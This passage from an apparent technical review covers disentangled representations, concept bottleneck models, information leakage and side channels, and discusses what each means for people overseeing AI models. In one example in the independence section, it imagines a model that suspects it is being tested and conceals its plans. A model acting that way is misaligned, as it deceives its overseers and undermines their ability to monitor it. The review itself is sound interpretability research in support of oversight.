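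The study also found that a penalty can reduce the dependence it targets while dependence increases in the representation that people read. Most of the methods penalise dependence between the noisy draws, but researchers usually take the means μ as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the draws generally fell while that of the means rose. The one exception was a method that penalised correlations between the means directly. To see how the two measures can diverge, suppose two latents have means with variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The draws have a correlation of 0.09 and a total correlation of 0.004, but the total correlation of the means is 0.83.

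The scores used to measure disentanglement are also debatable. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 models. It compares two models that look about equally disentangled. They score 0.66 and 0.33 on one standard metric but 0.77 and 0.94 on another, which reverses their order.

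### Labels and pairs

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images were enough to pick out well-disentangled ones. For dSprites, a collection of 737,280 images of simple shapes, that is about 0.01% of the data. Selection still worked when the researchers sorted each factor's values into at most five bins, made 10% of the labels random, or labelled only two factors, although this last change hurt more. Using the labels in training worked better than using them only to choose between finished models. Labels also help an overseer by attaching a name to a variable.

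Pairs of images can replace labels. If two images differ only in size, z₁ changes between them and z₂ stays the same, but u₁ and u₂ both change. Requiring some latents to stay fixed across each pair therefore rules out the rotation. Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that knowing how many factors differ between the images is enough, even without knowing which ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and a smooth, reversible process that turns factors into images.

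Their practical method does not require the number of changed factors. It compares the encoder's output for the two images and treats the latents that differ least as unchanged. It then averages the distributions of those latents across the two images and gives the decoder the same average for both, so a latent that mixed a changed factor with an unchanged one would lose information. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five data sets, the method reliably learned disentangled representations, and the researchers could select good models without labels.

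Pairs make it possible to separate the factors but not to tell which is which, since the theorem does not determine their order or scale. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses more generally which kinds of partial labels, matched pairs and rankings are sufficient. Pairs are easy to find in video, where little changes from one frame to the next. An overseer would need pairs that are harder to find, such as two cases in which a model's intentions differ but almost everything else is the same.

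### A grid of allowed values

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, restrict the latent code instead of adding information. Each latent has its own codebook of ten learned numbers, and the model rounds the encoder's output for that latent to the nearest one. Because these codebooks contain single numbers, unlike the vector codebooks described earlier, the possible codes form a grid.

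A grid discourages the rotation. If size and brightness each take ten evenly spaced values, their 100 combinations fit a ten-by-ten grid exactly. Their sum and difference each take 19 values, so they do not fit that grid. A flexible network could still assign the 100 combinations to the grid in a scrambled order. Hsu and colleagues discourage this with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simple mappings. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from grid to image will be close to the true one.

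They measured modularity, which is 1 if each latent carries information about only one factor and 0 if it carries equal amounts about all of them.

| Method | Average | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Latent quantization | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

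Quantization helped most on Shapes3D, which Hsu and colleagues describe as toyish, and less on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm. Without the weight decay, the average fell to 0.63, so most of the advantage over the β-VAE depended on it. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) later combined quantization with a total-correlation penalty and still found MPI3D difficult.

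Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have fitted their method to the benchmarks, whose factors take discrete values, as the method's latents do. They also say they do not understand why it performs as well as it does. This is a weakness for oversight because nobody can predict when the method will fail.

### Factor vectors trained on pairs

ArSyD, by Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024), in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, combines paired examples with a vector symbolic code. It represents an object as

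O = shape⊛V₁ + scale⊛V₂ + orientation⊛V₃ + …

where ⊛ is Plate's circular convolution and each factor's name stands for a fixed random vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder produces each value vector V as a weighted average of fixed random vectors from that factor's codebook.

The two images in each training pair differ in one factor, and a label identifies which. The system swaps the images' vectors for that factor, then has to reconstruct each image from the other's altered code. If the shape vector also encoded position, swapping shapes would move the object and increase the reconstruction error. Because of the labels, each part of the code is assigned to a named factor from the start.

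On dSprites, the shapes ArSyD reconstructed overlapped the originals by 98.37%, compared with 96.43% for a β-VAE and 97.11% for FactorVAE. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two shapes cover. These figures show that the prescribed code did not make reconstruction worse, but they do not measure separation. ArSyD also correctly reconstructed a square in the right half of the image, a combination missing from its training data.

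The separation was imperfect, as swapping orientation slightly distorted the shape. Korchemnyi and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn but a heart does not. As in NCP-ArchPreview, the averaging weights could also carry unintended information. Rounding them to a single entry would prevent this.

ArSyD's designers have to specify the number of factors in advance. That is easy for generated shapes but much harder for photographs, and Korchemnyi and colleagues present their results on celebrity portraits as preliminary.

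### Independence and the variables an overseer wants

An independence penalty can work as intended and still make a model's latents less useful to an overseer, because the properties that matter for oversight are often correlated. Suppose one variable measures how strongly a model suspects it is being tested and another measures how much it conceals its plans, and that they are jointly Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Representing them as two separate latents gives a total correlation of 0.51 nats, while representing their sum and difference gives zero, because those are independent. The penalty would therefore push training towards the sum and difference and away from the two variables the overseer can name. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement allows no correlations between factors, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic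 data.

Independence penalties may be more useful for the narrower task of separating labelled concepts from a side channel, a path to the output that bypasses those concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model built by Guide Labs, includes an independence loss alongside its named concepts.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves a version of the claim that language models already recover the factors behind a text through ordinary next-token training, but only for the last layer and under a condition that is difficult to verify in practice. Whether the same holds for intermediate layers, where an overseer would look for unwritten reasoning, remains an open problem.

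*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives an approximate formula for a language model's representation h of a text x:

h ≈ A₁ log p(z₁|x) + A₂ log p(z₂|x) + …

Each z is a concept such as tense or sentiment, log p(z|x) lists the log-probabilities of its possible values given the text, and the matrices A mix these together. If this is right, the concepts are present but mixed, so anyone interpreting the representation still has to find the matrices. The derivation defines concepts as human-interpretable, so it cannot guarantee that people can name the variables a method recovers from a real model.

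## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

A concept bottleneck network has a variable for each concept on a list that people choose before training, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". It first estimates these variables and then computes its answer from them alone. Training matches each variable to human annotations, so nobody has to work out afterwards what it stands for. The variables also lie on the only path to the output, as Gao and colleagues require of an intrinsically interpretable design. However, a variable can match its label well and still carry other information that helps with the answer, a phenomenon researchers call leakage.

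### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that pulls each neuron's output towards its concept's label. This divides the network into a concept predictor g, which turns the input x into concept estimates, and a label predictor f, which turns those estimates into an answer, f(g(x)). The training data must include concept labels, but the finished model needs only the input.

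Independent training fits the two parts separately, so f learns from the true concept labels, although in use it will receive g's estimates. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's estimates. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

A small λ lets training reshape the concept variables wherever that improves the answers. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

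Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee X-rays (typical error in grade) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
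| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

These results come from image networks of 2020. They mattered because earlier concept-based models had performed much worse than ordinary ones. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the bottleneck increased the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Joint training did best there, but under it, training on the task can change what the concept variables mean.

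The bird labels were also unusually convenient because a bird's species determined its concept labels exactly, which is rarely true of real concepts. Individual annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label for that species. If most crows in the data were annotated as having black wings, every crow got that label.

### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck lets a person change one concept and see how the answer changes. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set "bone spur" to absent and have f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by replacing the model's concept estimates with true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on the X-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

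Intervening on the bird models was less straightforward. In the sequential and joint versions, f receives raw scores that have not been converted to probabilities, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept to "present" by giving it the 95th percentile of its training scores, and to "absent" by giving it the 5th percentile.

Correcting the concepts of one X-ray model made it slightly worse. The model had been trained jointly with λ at only 0.01, so its concept variables had drifted away from the labels, and f had learned to rely on information in those variables that the true values did not contain.

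### Predicting parity from two useless questions

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how much a bottleneck can leak even when its concepts are irrelevant. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its bottleneck had only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data. The correct answer to both questions was then always no, so the concepts gave no information about parity. The model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with "3" and "4" and measured 67.3% accuracy.

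Mahinpei and colleagues used sequential training, so they finished training the concept predictor before using the parity labels. Leakage therefore does not require the task to influence how the concepts are learned. The label predictor only has to use information already present in the concept predictor's outputs.

The leaked information is in the soft scores. The concept predictor outputs a number rather than a plain "no", perhaps 0.02 for one image and 0.0003 for another. The number depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4", so different digits tend to receive different scores. In this model, the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

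Lockhart and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with four clusters of points. In a simplified version, a point's height is its raw score, and the concept is true if the height is above zero.

| Height of cluster | Concept | Label to predict | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | A | 0.12 |
| −1 | no | B | 0.27 |
| 1 | yes | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | B | 0.88 |

The concept doesn't help predict the label, since each answer occurs equally often with A and B. But the soft score identifies the cluster, which determines the label. With points scattered around the centres of such clusters, Lockhart and colleagues' model predicted the label correctly 85.6% of the time from soft scores and 49.5% from yes-or-no answers.

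Joint training makes leakage worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had variables for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but when they disagree it depends on the third, and the model has to guess. A bottleneck that carried only those two concepts could therefore be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained one was right more than 90% of the time, because training had encoded the third concept in the scores for the other two.

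An overseer would face this situation often, since nobody can list everything that affects a complicated decision. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor cannot see the real reason for a recommendation, and correcting the grade could change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

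### Yes-or-no answers

The obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the original scores soft concepts. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the parity test, rounding cut accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%. When they put the 3s and 4s back, the hard model scored 59.6% and the soft model scored 64.2%. A model using only the two concepts should score about 60%, because they show whether a digit is odd or even only for the fifth of digits that are 3s or 4s, and the model has to guess the rest.

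Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. In one data set used by Lockhart and colleagues, the points with one label were exactly those whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept identified the label. Accuracy was 51.9% with hard concepts and 99.7% with soft ones. As a compromise, Lockhart and colleagues ran the concept predictor many times with some neurons randomly switched off, rounded each result, and passed on the average. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on that data set but left it at 50.2% on parity. Averaging the soft scores instead still leaked information, giving 64.9% accuracy on parity.

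Even hard concepts can give the label predictor more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by splitting the space of images in two at random and recording which side each image fell on. They then used these concepts to predict parity for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
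| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A single yes-or-no answer gives little information about an image, but many together can greatly narrow down which image it is. A bottleneck with 112 hard attributes can transmit up to 112 bits, while naming one of 200 bird species takes fewer than eight.

Parisini and colleagues nevertheless state that hard bottlenecks have no leakage by definition. Their disagreement with Mahinpei and colleagues is mostly about what "leakage" means. Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true concept labels contain, and their hard models use independent training, so the task cannot distort the concepts. By that standard, a meaningless concept that the model predicts perfectly does not leak. Mahinpei and colleagues worry that a concept may be useful for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and rounding does not prevent that.

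Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to remove irrelevant concepts from the calculation. They replaced the learned label predictor with a fixed table of which concepts count towards which class, and labelled each training image only with concepts that belong to its true class. They report much less leakage. But their concept labels depend partly on the image's class, so an estimate of "pointed beak" could reflect a guess at the species as well as the shape of the beak.

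### Leakage as mutual information

Parisini and colleagues define two leakage scores using mutual information, I(a; b), and entropy, H(b), which is the total uncertainty about b. For concept i, let cᵢ be the true label, ĉᵢ the model's estimate and y the answer to the task. Concept-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Leakage is the information that the estimated concept carries about the label beyond what the true concept carries, as a share of the label's entropy. In the example with four clusters, the true concept gives 0 bits about the label and the soft score gives 1 bit. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Rounding the score reduces the leakage to 0.

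Interconcept leakage is the extra information that the estimates of two concepts carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts. The formula subtracts the relationship between the true labels, so it does not count real correlations as leakage. An independence penalty, like those used for disentanglement, would discourage these correlations.

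Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models on images of simple shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the models' concept estimates with the true values, the first model still got every answer right, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight data sets, concept-task leakage also correlated with the accuracy that models lost when given true concept values, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

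The same study identifies several causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in soft models, and passing on raw scores left more leakage than passing on probabilities. Incomplete concept lists increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and label predictors too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a simple label predictor because people can read it, but this choice can make the concepts less trustworthy.

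### A near-zero score without using the concepts

These scores measure what is in the concept estimates, not whether the model uses them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with synthetic benchmarks in which they know the exact rule that connects concepts to answers. In one, the model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types according to features such as the shape of the head, mouth and feet.

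The study compared a standard bottleneck with three newer designs. The concept embedding model gives each concept a vector instead of a single number, the probabilistic model gives each concept a distribution, and the energy-based model learns to score how well images, concepts and answers fit together. The leakage scores come from one training run of each design.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Accuracy change with its own rounded answers |
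|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer directly from its encoding of the image, so the information did not need to pass through the concept estimates. It used the concepts only after someone intervened. A low leakage score therefore does not show that a model uses its concepts.

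The last column describes a more revealing test, in which Skirzyński and colleagues intervened as usual but supplied the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, instead of the correct ones. No concept's value changed, so a model that relied only on those values should have been unaffected. The standard bottleneck was unaffected, but the other three models lost accuracy on the robots in question. The energy-based model failed even though it had the lowest leakage. The test doesn't distinguish leakage from a bypass, but it detects both and requires no concept labels.

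The robot experiment also shows the limits of correcting a model by hand. The training data included six of the ten types of foot, and the concept list covered only those six. Correcting every concept raised the standard bottleneck's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below an ordinary network's 88%, and no correction could describe a foot that was not on the list. When the list used a single concept for foot shape, flat or pointy, which covers all ten types, correction raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

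It also matters who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept the bottleneck most often got wrong. An automated overseer with good average accuracy may therefore help little if it tends to get the same concepts wrong as the model it oversees.

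The bottleneck was a large advantage on another task, checking completed Sudoku boards, which used one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models could leave a board to a person when their confidence was low. With a target of 99% accuracy on the boards they decided, the standard bottleneck decided 79.8% of boards and an ordinary network decided 2.6%. The bottleneck could learn to check each row, column and block separately, while the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once. This is probably close to the best case for a bottleneck, because the concepts are complete and the rule that combines them is simple.

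### Restricting each variable to its own concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a variable for containing everything about its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, a variable could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. In their terms, the usual method makes each variable sufficient for its concept but not minimal. The title is a little strong, since all the information does pass through the concept variables, but nothing limits how much they carry.

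Their remedy adds a penalty for anything in a variable that its concept does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each variable z, and the penalty comes to

γ × ½(z − target)²

where z is the value before the noise and γ sets the strength. Suppose a variable for "chess" takes the value 2.9 for Norwegian texts about chess and 3.1 for English ones. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise is already five times as large as the gap between them, so later layers can learn very little about the language.

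To measure what remained, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list. They then calculated how much the variables reduced uncertainty about those factors once the listed concepts were known. The table shows the results for the bird photographs and for photographs of a robot arm, where the task was to name an object's shape.

| Model | Arm: unlisted information | Arm: task accuracy | Birds: unlisted information | Birds: task accuracy |
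|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

Accuracy dropped to 24.9% because the listed concepts contain very little information about the object's shape. Two other designs that restrict what passes from the concepts to the label predictor reached only 24.2%, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's 99.9% must have come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against their method. That is right if the purpose is to find out how well the concepts alone can predict the label, but a developer would still need a better list of concepts before the model was useful. On the bird data, where the concepts are informative,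 a medium penalty barely reduced accuracy.

A weak penalty can also seem to prevent leakage when it doesn't. On a set of synthetic scenes, it left only 2.5% of the information about two unlisted colours, yet the model still named the object's shape with 100% accuracy, compared with 30.1% under the strong penalty. The variables must still have carried other information that gave away the shape. This kind of measurement covers only the factors that the researchers chose to check.

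In the same experiments, the energy-based design's internal encoding kept 47.1% of the information about the unlisted colours in the synthetic scenes, compared with 18.1% for the standard bottleneck and 45.5% for an ordinary network. Although the tasks and measures differ from those of Skirzyński and colleagues, this result fits their explanation that the design's low leakage score came from a bypass and not from clean concepts.

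The penalty made interventions more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary bottlenecks, while models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most. The penalty had much less effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs, where even a strong penalty reduced the unlisted information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is still difficult with such varied data.

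### Where the concepts come from

Research on concept bottlenecks has grown quickly. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, survey more than 100 papers, of which 2 appeared in 2020 and 50 in 2025. They trace the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to the design's assumption that the concepts capture everything in the input that is relevant to the answer. When this is false, the information the concepts miss is either lost, which reduces accuracy, or leaks through the bottleneck.

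The other central problem they identify is how to obtain the concepts. Early work assumed that people had annotated every training example with its concepts, which is rare. Many newer methods use a language model to suggest concepts and a model that compares images with text to label the examples. The evidence is also narrow, since 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed used the same collection of bird photographs.

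Automatic labels take little effort to produce, but models trained on them may get their accuracy from something other than the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one bottleneck on human labels and another on automatic ones, using 25 of the bird species and the original annotations for each photograph. The results come from a single run.

| Source of concept labels | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
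|---|---|---|
| People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Automatic | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The automatically labelled model gives far more accurate answers, but it loses nearly half its accuracy when it receives the true values of its own concepts. The label predictor must therefore have learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they are named after. On a set of skin-lesion images, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with clinicians' labels, but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% with automatic labels. Automatic labelling is especially tempting for language models, which would need labels for far more concepts than people could annotate by hand.

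## Side channels beside the concepts

A side channel is a set of unlabelled variables that the label predictor receives along with the named concepts. Designers add one because a list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters for a task. The side channel restores the accuracy lost when the list is incomplete, but it also lets the model make predictions without using the concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sorts small pictures into ten types of clothing using eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share one combination of concepts, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots share another. Each of the other four types has a unique combination. A model that classifies from the concepts alone can identify those four types but can do no better than chance within each group of three, so its accuracy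 is at most 60%.

An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 91.2% on this task, which it could only have done through leakage. When the researchers let each type of clothing depend only on the concepts relevant to it, accuracy fell to 57.1%. Adding a side channel to this stricter model raised accuracy to 92.4%, close to the 92.7% of an unconstrained network. The leaky bottleneck also passed information missing from the concepts to the output, but it mixed that information into the concept scores. A side channel keeps some of it in separate variables, which designers can measure, penalise or switch off.

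### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all such designs with one general model. From an input x, one part of the network predicts the concepts c and another computes the side channel z. A third part predicts the answer y from both:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z)

The sum is over all possible values of c and z, but many designs compute a single value for each, so it has only one term. The side channel can be a vector of free units, or a selector that picks which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts. In the concept embedding model, it consists of the vectors attached to each concept. The "unknown concepts" in Steerling-8B are also a side channel, since nobody has labelled them.

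The general model can run in two modes. Default mode uses the formula unchanged. Bottleneck mode replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can carry information about x to the answer. Designers can get p(z) by averaging the side channel over the training data or by learning a fixed value for it.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the side channel enabled and disabled. If disabling the side channel leaves 600 of 1,000 answers unchanged, the score is 60%. For a test set of that size, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence.

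Debot and Marra use the score to separate two properties that people often call interpretability: whether a person can follow the calculation that produces the answer, and whether every input to that calculation has a known meaning. For example, a readout could add up its inputs with fixed weights but put all the weight on one side-channel unit that already contains the answer. A person could follow that calculation without learning how the network reached the answer.

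### A task that needs a side channel despite complete concepts

A side channel can be necessary even when the concepts contain all the relevant information. Debot and Marra illustrate this with exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear readout, which computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs yes if the result is above zero, can't compute XOR from the two concepts alone.

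| c₁ | c₂ | Correct answer | Linear score | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b | below 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b | above 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b | above 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b | below 0 |

No choice of weights gets all four cases right. The two middle scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which has to be positive, but the first and last scores add up to the same expression, which has to be negative. The readout can get at most three cases right.

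A side channel solves the problem with two units, one for "c₁ but not c₂" and one for "c₂ but not c₁", so the readout only has to add them. These units contain no information beyond what is in the concepts, but the reasoning happens in them, and an overseer who looked at the readout would see only two unlabelled numbers with large weights.

A linear readout can therefore lead the network to do the computation in a part that nobody can read. A neural network used as the readout could compute XOR from the concepts alone, but its calculation would be harder to follow.

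### Training for accuracy and the penalty

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two tasks. In one, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were male, young or attractive, using other facial attributes as concepts, though these don't provide enough information for the task. In the other, models added two handwritten digits, using the identity of each digit as a concept, which is all the task requires. The researchers rounded the concepts to yes or no and kept the task from influencing how the network learned them, which prevented most leakage through concept scores.

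Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Even models with neural readouts did this on the addition task, where they could have computed every answer from the concepts. The loss was the same whichever path the information took, so training did not favor the concepts.

To change this, Debot and Marra added a penalty:

total loss = task loss + α × concept loss + β × (difference between the two modes' predictions)

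The difference can be a symmetric version of the KL divergence. Raising β makes the model rely less on its side channel but may reduce accuracy. On the addition task, models with neural readouts reached high accuracy while barely relying on the side channel.

Models with linear readouts could be accurate only by depending on the side channel. For instance, a linear score for "the sum is 9" would have to be high for 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 but low for 0 + 0 and 9 + 9, which is the XOR problem again. A design that applies learned logic rules also failed at first, although its rules were expressive enough in principle. It became nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence from the side channel when the researchers gave it rules extracted from decision trees.

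On the photographs, the penalty barely changed the best linear model's accuracy, which was 84.75% with it and 84.94% without. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to side-channel units without the penalty, but to concepts such as grey hair with it. Penalised models also responded more strongly when someone corrected their concepts.

However, agreement between the modes shows only that the concepts would have been enough to produce the answer, not that the model used them. A neural readout could in principle use the concepts when it detects the fixed value of z and use only the side channel the rest of the time. If both paths gave the right answer, the score would be 100% even though the concepts had no influence in normal use. The stronger response to corrections suggests that this was not what mainly happened in these experiments, but the score alone could not rule it out.

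It is also an average, so a model could score 99% and use its side channel only in the 1% of cases that an overseer most wants to understand.

### Dropping the side channel during training

A simpler remedy is to switch off the whole side channel at random during training, so that the model learns to predict without it. Kalampalikis and colleagues did this with a probability p that the designer chooses. They measured the importance of each path, the concepts and the side channel, with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. With two paths, the concepts' credit is the average of what they add alone and what they add when the side channel is already present.

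Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1.0, the side channel alone by 1.6, and both together by 2.0. Each one's credit is the average of its reduction alone and the reduction it adds to the other, so the concepts get (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 and the side channel gets (1.6 + 1.0)/2 = 1.3. The concepts' share, which Kalampalikis and colleagues call Concept Channel Importance, is 0.7/2.0 = 0.35. They recommend keeping this share above 0.5.

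Meeting that threshold means only that the concepts matter more than the side channel. In the clothing task, the concepts' share was 0.80, well above the threshold, but shuffling the side channel between pictures still cut accuracy by 35 percentage points. The dependence is easy to justify here because the side channel varied most for types such as T-shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts cannot identify, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can.

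Dropout matters more as the concept list gets shorter. On the bird photographs, with p at 0.1, the concepts' share fell below one half once the researchers removed about 40% of the concepts. With p at 0.8, the share stayed above one half even with only about 10% of the concepts left.

Debot and Marra compared dropout with their penalty on the celebrity photographs. Dropout made the model less dependent on the side channel, but only up to the point where accuracy would have suffered. Another method, which trains the concept path to predict as much as it can by itself, barely helped. Both methods encourage a model to use its concepts, but a model can use them heavily and still rely on the side channel for its final answer.

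### Separating the side channel from the concepts

Another approach is to keep information about the named concepts out of the side channel, so that the model has to get it from the concept variables. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of doing this. One penalises the covariance between the concepts and the side channel. Another, called whitening, transforms all the variables so that they are approximately uncorrelated.

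Both remove only linear relationships, which may not be enough. For example, if c₁ and c₂ are independent and each is true half the time, a unit that computes their XOR is uncorrelated with either one, even though the two together determine its value.

The third method uses mutual information to penalise every kind of dependence between the concepts and the side channel. A second network learns to predict the side channel from the concepts. The penalty is large when the network's prediction for an image fits that image's side channel much better than it fits the side channel of a randomly chosen image.

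Zabounidis and colleagues tested which path the models relied on by replacing the concepts with the correct ones, then by replacing them with those of another image, and finally by scrambling the side channel. The table gives the accuracy on the bird photographs with the full list of concepts, which determines the species exactly.

| Model | Unmodified | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
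|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Unrestricted side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Correcting the concepts raised the unrestricted model's accuracy from 79% to 93%, but the model was still right 75% of the time when it received the concepts of a different bird. The side channel had evidently learned to identify the species by itself, and the concepts may mainly have settled cases in which the side channel's output was ambiguous. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a good response to correct concepts does not rule out substantial leakage of concept information into the side channel.

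The mutual-information penalty worked best, though its 19% is still far above the 2% of the model with no side channel. It also worked best on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. The concepts there were 20 broader categories of five classes each, so even perfect concepts alone allow only 20% accuracy. When given another image's concepts, the unrestricted model's accuracy fell only from 60% to 59%, while the penalised model's fell from 60% to 8%. Correct concepts raised accuracy to 72% for the unrestricted model and 83% for the penalised model.

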